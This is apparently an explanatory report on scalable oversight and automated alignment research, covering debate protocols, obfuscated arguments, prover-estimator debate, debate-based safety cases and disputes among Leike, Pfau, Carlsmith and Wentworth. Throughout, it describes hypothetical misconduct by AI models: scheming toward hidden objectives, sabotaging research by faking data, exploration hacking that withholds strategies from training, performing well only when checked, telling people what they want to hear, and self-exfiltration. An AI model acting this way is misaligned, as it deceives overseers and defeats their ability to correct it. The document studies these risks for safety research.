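The trained judge's lower error means its ratings are closer to the experts'. Several experts contributed ratings, but only Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques. If she underrates a certain kind of objection, the judge will probably learn to underrate it too. Where the untrained model was right and Cooper was wrong, training would make the judge worse while improving its error score. Cooper rechecked the ratings where she and the strongest models disagreed most. This may have removed some mistakes, but not those that she and the models share.

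Other studies of AI judges have used less consistent human ratings. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare pairs of arguments from online debates. The best model matched the crowdworker's verdict 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for random guessing. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we do not know how often two people would have agreed.

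AI judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model's judgments of arguments matched the human majority 72 per cent of the time, while two people agreed 56 per cent of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time, though the study used only ten pairs of reports. A model can achieve this by predicting the most common opinion, even if it is wrong.

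LMCA's raters agree with each other much more closely, which makes their ratings a better target for training. To find out whether the judge has learned more than Cooper's opinions, researchers could take the critiques whose ratings changed most during training and ask philosophers from outside the team whether the old or new rating is fairer, without telling them which is which. A preference for the new ratings would be stronger evidence if it came from philosophers who disagree with Cooper about the underlying questions.

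## Using debate to assess whether an AI system is safe

Even with a good judge of short critiques, a developer would need to answer the larger question of whether to release the next model. Bowkis and colleagues call the answer an overall safety assessment. It is a calibrated estimate, based on a whole body of evidence, of the probability that the model is not scheming. They count a model as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. "Calibrated" means that if an assessor gives many models a 99 per cent chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 of them are.

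Developers have to use indirect evidence to assess whether an AI system is safe, because they cannot test this by giving it a chance to do serious harm. They have to judge how much can be concluded from honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of the model's internal workings. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents also helps to assess the next, so a single wrong assessment could let a scheming model help assess its successor.

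Suppose two AI systems debate the claim "the next model is not scheming" in front of a human judge.

### Splitting the claim

The procedure comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who based it on the hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debate might go like this:

1. The first debater says that the model is not scheming and gives three subclaims in support. The model behaved honestly in every test, the tests would have exposed a scheming model, and the model will behave the same way after release.
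2. The opponent picks one subclaim to attack, say the second.
3. The first debater splits that subclaim again. Researchers trained another model to scheme, the tests caught it, and it resembles the next model closely enough for the result to apply.
4. The opponent attacks the claim that the tests caught it. They continue until only a small question is left, such as whether a test log records a detection on a certain day. The judge decides that question, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate.

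The judge sees only one path through a large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur may not understand the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, if both debaters always choose their best attack or defence, the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree.

Splitting also makes long arguments manageable. If a calculation has 1,024 steps, the first debater can state the result at the end and at the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they split that half the same way. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to check.

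### What the honest side needs

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can in principle settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took, even if the judge can make only quick checks. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. For the honest side to win in practice, several things have to be true:

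- Whenever a claim is false, at least one of the subclaims offered for it is false, or they do not support it.
- The honest debater can find the faulty part.
- The judge decides the last step correctly.
- Training teaches the debaters to play close to their best.

The debaters must also be able to show the judge evidence they cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A model's hidden objective is a little like that coin, although tests give indirect evidence about it.

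Researchers have since tried to remove the need for unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But their debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's reasoning was short. The debaters can then explore only part of it, and the honest one needs to know which part is wrong.

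### One false step in a hundred

Suppose the next model is scheming, and a debater argues in 100 steps that it is not. Exactly one step is false. The opponent has good reason to think that the model is scheming, and therefore that the argument contains a mistake, but neither debater knows which step is wrong.

The opponent can only pick a step at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge checks a true step and the false conclusion wins. Even with time to check 50 steps, the judge would have only an even chance of finding the mistake.

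The judge could side with an opponent who insists that something must be wrong. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about 100 true steps, and the two debates would look almost the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A debater can know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. A debater who falsely claims that the number has none can split the claim in two, saying that there are no factors below some number *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one half is false, but to say which, they would have to come close to factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this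 trick to work on a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest argument.

They also give a recipe that works for almost any subject. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50 per cent chance of being true and makes two claims, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims with one falsehood among them, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, still with only one falsehood.

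Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were long too, and two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

They concluded that we can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be right to feel 90 per cent sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write down steps that a layperson could verify. A researcher who distrusts a model after studying dozens of others could easily be in this position.

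### Probabilities instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. At the end, a person judges the last one. If the estimator gave it a probability *p*, the prover's final reward is

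- *judgement* − *p* if the prover said that the estimate was too low;
- *p* − *judgement* if the prover said that it was too high.

The judgement is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Consider the argument with 100 steps again, and suppose for simplicity that the whole debate takes one round. The estimator doesn't know which step is false, so it gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover picks a step and says that the estimate is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is the false one, the prover loses 0.99. On average it gets

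0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover could get a higher reward only if it were better than the estimator at identifying which steps are true, and it isn't. Hiding a mistake where nobody can find it therefore no longer increases the prover's reward.

The prover also earns a reward in earlier rounds if the estimator's estimates are inconsistent with each other. Otherwise the estimator could accept all the subclaims and still call the main claim unlikely. These rewards grow each round, so an honest prover who catches the estimator in a late round recovers all its earlier losses.

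Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average reward if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can hold a prover that always lies to an average reward close to zero, without using much more computing power than the prover. This second result does not require stability. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which used a faulty definition of stability.

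Stability limits how much small errors can add up. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being judged wrongly,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The lower ρ is, the less small errors in the steps threaten the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being true, ρ is 100. A 1 per cent chance of error at each step could then make it certain that some step is wrong, if no two errors occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is 4. A 1 per cent chance of error in each study then leaves at most a 4 per cent chance that the claim is false.

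Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed before the debaters learn anything from the rewards grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With one round and a ρ of 100, training needs about 100 debates, so a developer might as well check all 100 steps.

### Are arguments about scheming stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions people care about fall into two groups. The first is mathematical proofs, which depend on every step but which computers can check. The second is scientific claims based on plenty of noisy evidence, which should mostly be stable, so prover-estimator debate could handle them.

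The argument that a model is not scheming belongs partly to each group. The test results are like the drug studies, since a few bad tests among hundreds would change little. But the reasoning from good behaviour in tests to the absence of a hidden objective is more like a proof, because every step has to hold, and no computer can check it. In the debate above, the main claim needs all three subclaims, which gives a ρ of 3. That is acceptable for a single round. But if the debaters keep splitting each subclaim into three, then after five rounds there are 243 points that must all be true, and the debate saves little work compared with checking each one.

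Some conceptual arguments would do better. If several separate reasons suggest that training favours honest AI systems, and the conclusion needs only most of them, it can still hold if one of them fails. But I expect long chains of reasoning to be more common in this subject, and judges need the most help with those.

Rejecting an unstable argument may be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that when human judgements are imprecise, people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many such judgements. A developer who follows this advice will sometimes hold back a safe model, which is a mistake on the side of caution. But the developer cannot infer from a verdict of "not shown to be safe" whether the model is scheming.

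A low ρ doesn't help if the judge is wrong about the last step. The estimator's reward depends on what the judge decides, so if judges tend to overrate some kind of evidence, the estimator does best by overrating it too.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if a developer had trained the system through debate. The developer would use debate to teach the model to be honest, rather than to assess a finished model. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

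In their example, an AI company uses the model to do research, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, perhaps by faking data. The company has to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A model that plays this well gives few wrong answers.
- It continues to give few wrong answers while in use, because the company keeps training it on its new work.
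- The remaining mistakes are too few to cause a disaster.

The first claim fails if the model practises exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain good strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no method they trust, which they call a major gap.

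The second claim depends on a debate protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments, on stability, and on human judges who make no large systematic errors on the last step. Buhl and colleagues expect the requirement on judges to be among the hardest to meet. A company could measure its judges' accuracy in mathematics, but the result might not carry over to questions without an answer key.

Ambiguous words are another problem. A prover could use "scheming" in one sense in the first subclaim and another in the third, and a judge who sees only one of these subclaims would not notice. Prover-estimator debate has no defence against this, but Barnes and Christiano's protocol saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant.

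Buhl and colleagues support the fourth claim by restricting what the model can do. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes a series of debates, and then resets the data centre. Effective sabotage would require many bad actions within one session, so a low error rate is enough.

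Deciding whether to release the next model is different because one wrong answer can cause a disaster. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly may still be wrong about this one. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate are also averages over many questions. Buhl and colleagues accept that their low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous systems, and describe the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques".

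### Why good research could still mislead

A year later, three of the four people who wrote the sketch joined Aleksandr Bowkis to write *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about what can go wrong even if the AI agents doing the research are not scheming. Their argument has several steps:

1. The goal is an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and shows a low risk.
2. To produce one, somebody has to decide what indirect evidence shows about the model, and then combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Both are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
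3. Agents that learn from human judgements on such tasks will copy people's systematic errors.
4. The agents' errors will be harder to find than human researchers' errors.
5. A mistake may come to light only after a dangerous model is already in use.
6. The agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval alone cannot teach them to.

Training on approval leaves some errors behind, and agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test under the name "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can work out that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can produce more work than people have time to review, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

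Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for these tasks. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, including debate, and they raise two problems with it.

### Small questions that are still hard

The first problem is that some of the subclaims will still need fuzzy judgement. A debate about scheming might depend on how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next model. Experts may disagree about this, but existing protocols rely on one person being able to answer every such question clearly and correctly. If the judge gets it wrong, any assessment that cites the experiment could be wrong too.

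Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a question can still be useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They think it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

In a debate, the condition has to hold for the hardest part, because the opponent chooses what to attack. Suppose a sound argument has ten parts, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about nine of them but only 60 per cent of the time about the tenth. An opponent who knows this will attack the tenth part every time, and the judge will reject the argument in 40 per cent of debates. If the judge would have been right about the undivided claim 65 per cent of the time, the debate has made the judge less accurate, even though nine of the ten parts were much easier to judge.

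### Ten papers and one assumption

The second problem arises when the subclaims are recombined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory could weaken the evidence from all ten.

Suppose a developer starts with even odds, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds in favour of safety. Ten doublings give 1,024 to 1, so the chance of scheming is

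1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that all ten results depend on the assumption that the model cannot tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, a scheming model would have behaved well in the tests anyway. The papers then show nothing, and the chance of scheming is still 50 per cent. If the developer is 90 per cent sure of the assumption after seeing all the evidence, the chance of scheming is

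0.9 × 0.1 per cent + 0.1 × 50 per cent ≈ 5 per cent

This is about fifty times as high, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. More papers of the same kind would hardly lower the figure, because even a thousand could not bring it below 5 per cent while the developer still sees a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false. Evidence that raised confidence in the assumption to 99 per cent would lower the figure to about 0.6 per cent.

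A debate could easily miss the assumption that the papers share. If the opponent attacks one of the papers, the judge will find that the paper is sound. A good opponent would attack the shared assumption instead, but the judge would then have to decide how doubtful it is and how many of the papers depend on it. Debate in its original form doesn't help the judge do this, because it breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if all the parts are true. A safety assessment has to combine pieces of evidence that each give the conclusion only some support.

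Later protocols partly deal with dependence. Barnes and Christiano have debaters take their earlier answers into account. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, a debater can give *A* a 50 per cent chance and then give *B* a zero per cent chance if *A* is true. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims within a round, which can represent any dependence between them. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the proof allows the estimator computing power that grows with the cube of the number of combinations, which here is over a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that each claim splits into only a few subclaims. The proof gives an upper limit, so a trained model might need far less computing power, but a real assessment could involve hundreds of papers.

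In real research, the developer has no list of the assumptions that papers share. Papers' errors can be correlated because the same model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or they use the same methods and concepts. Three papers can be independent in pairs but not all together, so comparing papers two at a time would miss the connection. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

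A developer could base the assessment on only a few key papers. This makes the evidence easier to combine but means trusting whoever chose the papers, which may be an AI agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent run a few new studies designed to capture what all the research has found. Another agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had captured. People would have less to check, though the new studies could share the same assumption as the old ones.

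### Tests with known answers

Researchers can try out a protocol on similar questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such questions:

- *Tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot.* Researchers would give non-experts the help of a debate and see whether their answers move closer to the experts'. The experiment suggested earlier, in which people without philosophical training rate LMCA's critiques, would be a test of this kind.
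- *Research that finished after a model's training data ends.* The researchers know how the project turned out, but the model does not. They could give it the early notes, code and meeting records and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with unpublished papers, but they were testing AI agents and did not use debate.

Such tests could also cover dependent evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to predict sets of correlated events. For instance, an agent might estimate the chance that ten ships using the same port will all arrive late. If it multiplies ten separate probabilities, evaluators could see from the records that it was overconfident. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

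The first kind of test treats the experts' answers as correct, so it would not expose errors the experts share. Finished research gives firmer answers, but mainly to questions that experiments could eventually settle. Good results would therefore be only moderate evidence that a protocol can assess the claim "the next model is not scheming". Bad results would be more informative, because a protocol that cannot combine evidence about late ships is unlikely to do better with evidence about hidden objectives.

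## Why researchers disagree about transfer

No published experiment appears to show whether critique or debate helps people judge conceptual alignment research, so researchers argue from other evidence. Some draw on how people check each other's work, others on the history of science or their experience with current models. They disagree about how much of the research needs conceptual judgement and whether AI can help with it.

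### Checking work and producing it

The optimistic case starts from the claim that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that people can usually recognise good work with less skill or effort than they would need to produce it. Jan Leike wrote in a 2022 post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that this holds in many domains and is "true for alignment research as well". In 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever were leading a team at OpenAI that planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (AXRP's *24*, 2023, a podcast interview with Leike).

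Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave everyday examples of evaluation being easier than generation. Seeing who is winning a match is easier than playing well, and choosing a smartphone is easier than building one. A programmer who would struggle to find a bug can quickly confirm it if a critic names the faulty line and an input that triggers it. Leike also mentioned exceptions, such as signing your name, which is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. But he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

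Leike sorted tasks into levels by how much help people need to evaluate them:

- People can reliably evaluate level 1 tasks alone.
- They can reliably evaluate level 2 tasks with an AI assistant whose own training covered only level 1 tasks.
- For level 3 tasks they need an assistant that works at level 2, and so on.

Writing a large program is a level 2 task because a person might miss many of the bugs but can verify each one that an assistant points out. Leike hoped that level 2 would also yield alignment research free of any flaw that people could confirm once someone pointed it out.

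However, research could meet that standard either because it has no serious flaws or because people cannot confirm its flaws. For example, experts may disagree about whether the objection about representation identifies a flaw in the honesty argument.

Leike himself noted that a model might be better than its developers at telling which tasks they can evaluate, and might not do what they want on the others. He added that progress is hard to measure, because researchers need tasks that are realistic and too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, but that have known answers. He recommended adding a flaw to a real answer and testing whether an assistant helps people find it, as Saunders and colleagues had done. An audience member objected that the assistant might detect signs of tampering instead of the faulty reasoning.

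Training can also take away the evaluator's advantage. In the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argues that selecting research because it looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound argument and 5 per cent of unsound ones. Given 100 of each, the reviewer accepts 105 arguments, of which about 95 per cent are sound. If training on the reviewer's verdicts teaches a model to make all its unsound arguments resemble the five that got through, the reviewer accepts all 200. Only half of the accepted arguments are now sound, although the reviewer is no worse at evaluating them. The discussion also includes a comment that nobody knows how large this effect would be in alignment research.

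### Leike's case in 2026

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has since emphasized the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. He wrote in a post on X about the company's automated alignment researchers that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team spent much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for do not benefit from reasoning. This is consistent with the 2025 LMCA results, in which reasoning modes made little difference, although a later test found a larger benefit.

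Leike is nevertheless more optimistic than he was, and gives several reasons why automating alignment research need not wait for a solution to fuzzy tasks. One is that researchers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand what such a model produces.

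He also points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. In automated auditing, for instance, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal by this measure between May and November 2025, though he calls the measure very imperfect.

Finally, he thinks developers can compensate for a model's poor research taste. Agents could try many ideas, including ones a better researcher would dismiss, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. Decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of his team's time.

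Repeating an experiment helps rule out lucky results but does little to prevent misinterpretation. If the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' TabPFN project had repeated its experiments a hundred times, it would have confirmed that the signals it chose failed, but not that all others would. The time a decision takes also doesn't show how much depends on it, since a researcher may decide in a minute what a result means, and months of later work may be based on that decision.

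Leike accepts that his evidence comes from alignment "on easy mode", while people can still understand what models do. He writes that once people cannot, improving a model will be more like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

### Errors that models share

Jacob Pfau's *Scalable oversight at Resolution* responds to Leike's post. Pfau, who co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper, worries less about whether models have good enough taste on average than about what happens to their mistakes.

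He argues that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, even though individual researchers often judge badly. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, they may all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 per cent of the time. All three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they are copies of one model that always err together. Using the same model as researcher and critic could therefore give people false confidence.

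It is an empirical question how similar AI systems' mistakes are. Using different systems clearly helped in Litvak's test on psychology papers, but the errors that every system missed were all omissions.

Pfau also argues that people cannot isolate the fuzzy parts of research and check them. An agent writing code for an experiment has to decide how to organise it so that others can follow, what to plot, and which patterns are worth mentioning. There are too many of these decisions to check, and a critic who reads only the finished paper will miss some of them, such as a decision not to make a particular plot.

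Pfau's third concern is that these mistakes may become more common. People who publish a proof usually also explain it in words, and models can learn from such examples how a good explanation relates to a valid proof. As models move beyond what people have done, they will have fewer examples to learn from. Their training will then depend more on people's preferences, which Pfau considers much less reliable.

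A defender of Leike's plan could reply that many of these decisions hardly matter, since a badly chosen plot seldom overturns a result. People will also keep reviewing the important findings for some time and can change the agents' instructions when they notice a repeated mistake. As long as the goal is only to match human researchers, developers can train on examples collected from them. These measures would work for mistakes that reviewers notice, but Pfau worries mainly about subtle ones that they miss.

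### Checkable research first

Carlsmith expects some alignment research to be much easier to automate than the rest, and divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* work, they look at whether a clear numerical measure improved.
- In *normal science*, they also ask whether an experiment was useful and what its results mean, but they can test their answers with further experiments or check them with mathematics.
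- In *conceptual research*, they mainly have to think and argue.

People have been good at evaluating normal science but much worse at evaluating philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements persist.

He regards much alignment research as normal science with some unusual advantages. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internals far more easily than neuroscientists can study a brain, and they can run experiments at the speed of a computer.

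Carlsmith's plan is to automate this empirical research first, then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could

- keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help;
- build a simulated civilisation, have people and models forecast its future, and run the simulation to see who was right;
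- study how a model's behaviour on easy tasks carries over to harder ones.

The last of these would help people evaluate the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who hears a detailed alibi from a suspect. The detective believes it partly because the story is consistent and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent so much detail. The same story would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. Similarly, a reader who cannot fully check a model's argument has more reason to trust it if experiments show that the model tries to give good arguments.

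Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. But his plan only requires people to evaluate research as good as that of the best human experts, which should be substantially easier than evaluating superhuman research.

The plan would be circular if people needed a lot of automated conceptual research to build the automated researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they do not, just as building an AI system that can do physics need not require much physics. But he acknowledges that deciding whether the automated researcher is safe would be partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues consider such assessments hard to supervise, and people would have to make this one before the automated researcher could help.

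### Judgement inside normal science

One objection to Carlsmith's division is that normal science also requires a lot of conceptual judgement. In Kirgis and colleagues' Personas project, someone had to realise that the agent's word counts might measure vocabulary instead of personality. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed this. If agents learn only from the results of experiments, they may not get good at noticing such problems, and automating empirical research may be harder than the plan assumes.

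Carlsmith's definition partly answers this, because it depends on how people evaluate research rather than on the thinking behind it. Once someone doubts the word counts, researchers can test whether a "cheerful" model also behaves cheerfully where typical cheerful words would be out of place. Biology and physics need the same kind of judgement, so companies have a commercial reason to make models good at it. Carlsmith warns that companies might succeed too late, or only with models powerful enough to be dangerous.

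But researchers can run such a test only if someone has raised the suspicion. They can investigate a critic's claim that a measure is faulty, but they have no comparable way to check its claim that a paper has no problems. Evaluation may well be easier than generation for the objections a critic makes, but that doesn't help researchers find the ones it leaves out.

Another objection is that the three categories distract from what matters, which is how easily people can verify a piece of work. A work's category does not always match how easy it is to verify. The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is philosophical, yet a reader can refute it by imagining a single case. Economists have plenty of data but often cannot run controlled experiments, which makes their disputes harder to resolve. Carlsmith's argument also depends on ease of evaluation, and he uses the categories to explain what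 makes work easy or hard to evaluate. The difference matters for someone carrying out his plan because "empirical research" includes some interpretations that are hard to verify, and automating everything with that label would mean automating those too.

### The client who cannot recognise good work

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares people who want AI to solve alignment to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but she doesn't understand the subject well enough to see why. Wentworth expects the main obstacle to outsourcing alignment research to be the client's ignorance, not the expert's ability.

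In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model just predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, and the boss decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth thinks many people would spot this mistake, but he expects real ones to be more subtle.

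Wentworth thinks that recognising an expert takes some expertise. A person who cannot tell good alignment research from bad cannot reliably reward a model for the good kind. Trial and error will not solve the problem either, because that person doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Wentworth advises learning more about alignment, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

Jonathan Paulson replied to the post that people often hand over intellectual work successfully, and that Tim Cook could not design every part of an iPhone. Wentworth answered that in such cases the buyer usually could have done the work, only wants to impress other non-experts, or is buying a standard product. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers and got a mess. Simon Fischer replied that you don't have to be a programmer to see that an app is slow and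 buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not afford to keep paying developers until he found a good one.

A commenter, DirectedEvolution, observed that the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccines were hard to achieve but easy to verify. Non-experts can commission such projects because they can see whether the projects succeeded. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth agreed that alignment currently has no comparable test.

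The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that if people cannot recognise a good solution, alignment research by humans is doomed too. Wentworth replied that people who want to leave the problem to AI have usually not tried to understand it deeply. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said this did not describe him. He wants researchers to work on alignment now, partly so that they are better able to automate it later. He thinks that if today's researchers could succeed given much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability. Wentworth called him a good role model in this respect, so the two agree that the people in charge should be experts.

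The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote in a later review that the post does not fully engage with the principle that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that principle were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment could not convince other people that they had. She thinks a sufficiently cautious developer could get some benefit from AI research by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal.

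### Whether a critic can supply the understanding

An AI critic might be able to give the client the understanding she lacks. It could ask her to draw two perpendicular lines on a sheet of paper and then add a third perpendicular to both. After a few attempts, she would probably see why seven lines are impossible. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics gave judges similar help by finding an input on which a program failed.

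But if the critic only tells her that the lines are impossible, she has one more expert she does not understand. In a debate, she would also hear an opponent give the answer she wants, that the lines are possible in principle. When judges chose the wrong answer on Kenton and colleagues' logic test, the losing debater had often explained the flaw correctly.

The honesty argument probably falls in between. A critic could help a reader understand the dispute better, but the reader might still be unable to decide it. A reader who learned the subject from the critic would also struggle to tell whether the explanation was one-sided.

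Researchers could test this with LMCA by giving the same critic to novices and to people experienced with conceptual arguments. If critics supply most of the understanding, the novices' ratings should move close to those of the experienced group. If critics mainly help people who already understand the subject, the experienced group should gain more, at least on critiques that neither group could rate well alone.

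### From checkable tasks to fuzzy ones

Models may become good at conceptual work without much training on it. Carlsmith thinks developers may end up training models on tasks with clear numerical measures until the models' general skills carry over to tasks that are hard to evaluate. Newer and larger models have generally done better on LMCA, which is some evidence for this, but Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Carlsmith also warns that the skills may carry over only in much more powerful models, which are more likely to scheme.

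A model also has to use its skill honestly. It could become very good at judging alignment arguments and still tell people what they want to hear, and a rise in its general ability would not show whether it was doing so.

Kosoy asks how non-experts could know that a model's training on other tasks had carried over to alignment research. Carlsmith offers a partial answer with an example from physics. If researchers can evaluate problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Good results would be evidence that the model can also handle difficulty 3.

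This assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step before it. That may be reasonable for physics problems, but going from physics to arguments about honesty and simplicity is a different kind of step. To test the assumption directly, researchers need a way to score fuzzy tasks. Expert ratings like LMCA's can provide scores, but only for the kinds of argument experts have rated, and only to the extent that the experts are right. A scheming model could also do well whenever it detected that people could check its answers, and Carlsmith accepts that this kind of test does not work on such models.

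Leike explained on X that Anthropic gave its automated researchers the problem of training a strong model with weak supervision because progress on it would let them work on fuzzier problems. But the agents' score measured success on questions with an answer key, so it doesn't show whether their methods would transfer to fuzzier problems.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

Some questions about AI systems have a clear answer that nobody can safely find out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this could slow alignment research compared with work on making models more capable. Developers can usually try an idea for making a model more capable and see whether it works. Alignment may have fewer tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome, and the note suggests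 that the lack of such feedback could be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

The claim that a model would not copy itself to outside computers if it had the chance is crisp in the sense that experts could easily agree on what would count as copying. But the most direct test is to give the model a real chance, and if the claim is false, the test could cause the harm it was meant to rule out.

Researchers can instead give the model a fake opportunity inside a sealed system. If it does nothing, they have to argue that it did not recognise the opportunity as fake. They can also test a weaker model, but then they have to argue that the stronger one would behave the same way. Both tests replace a question that has a clear answer with a dispute about how much can be inferred from indirect evidence. AI critics can point out weaknesses in the inference, but they cannot settle the dispute.

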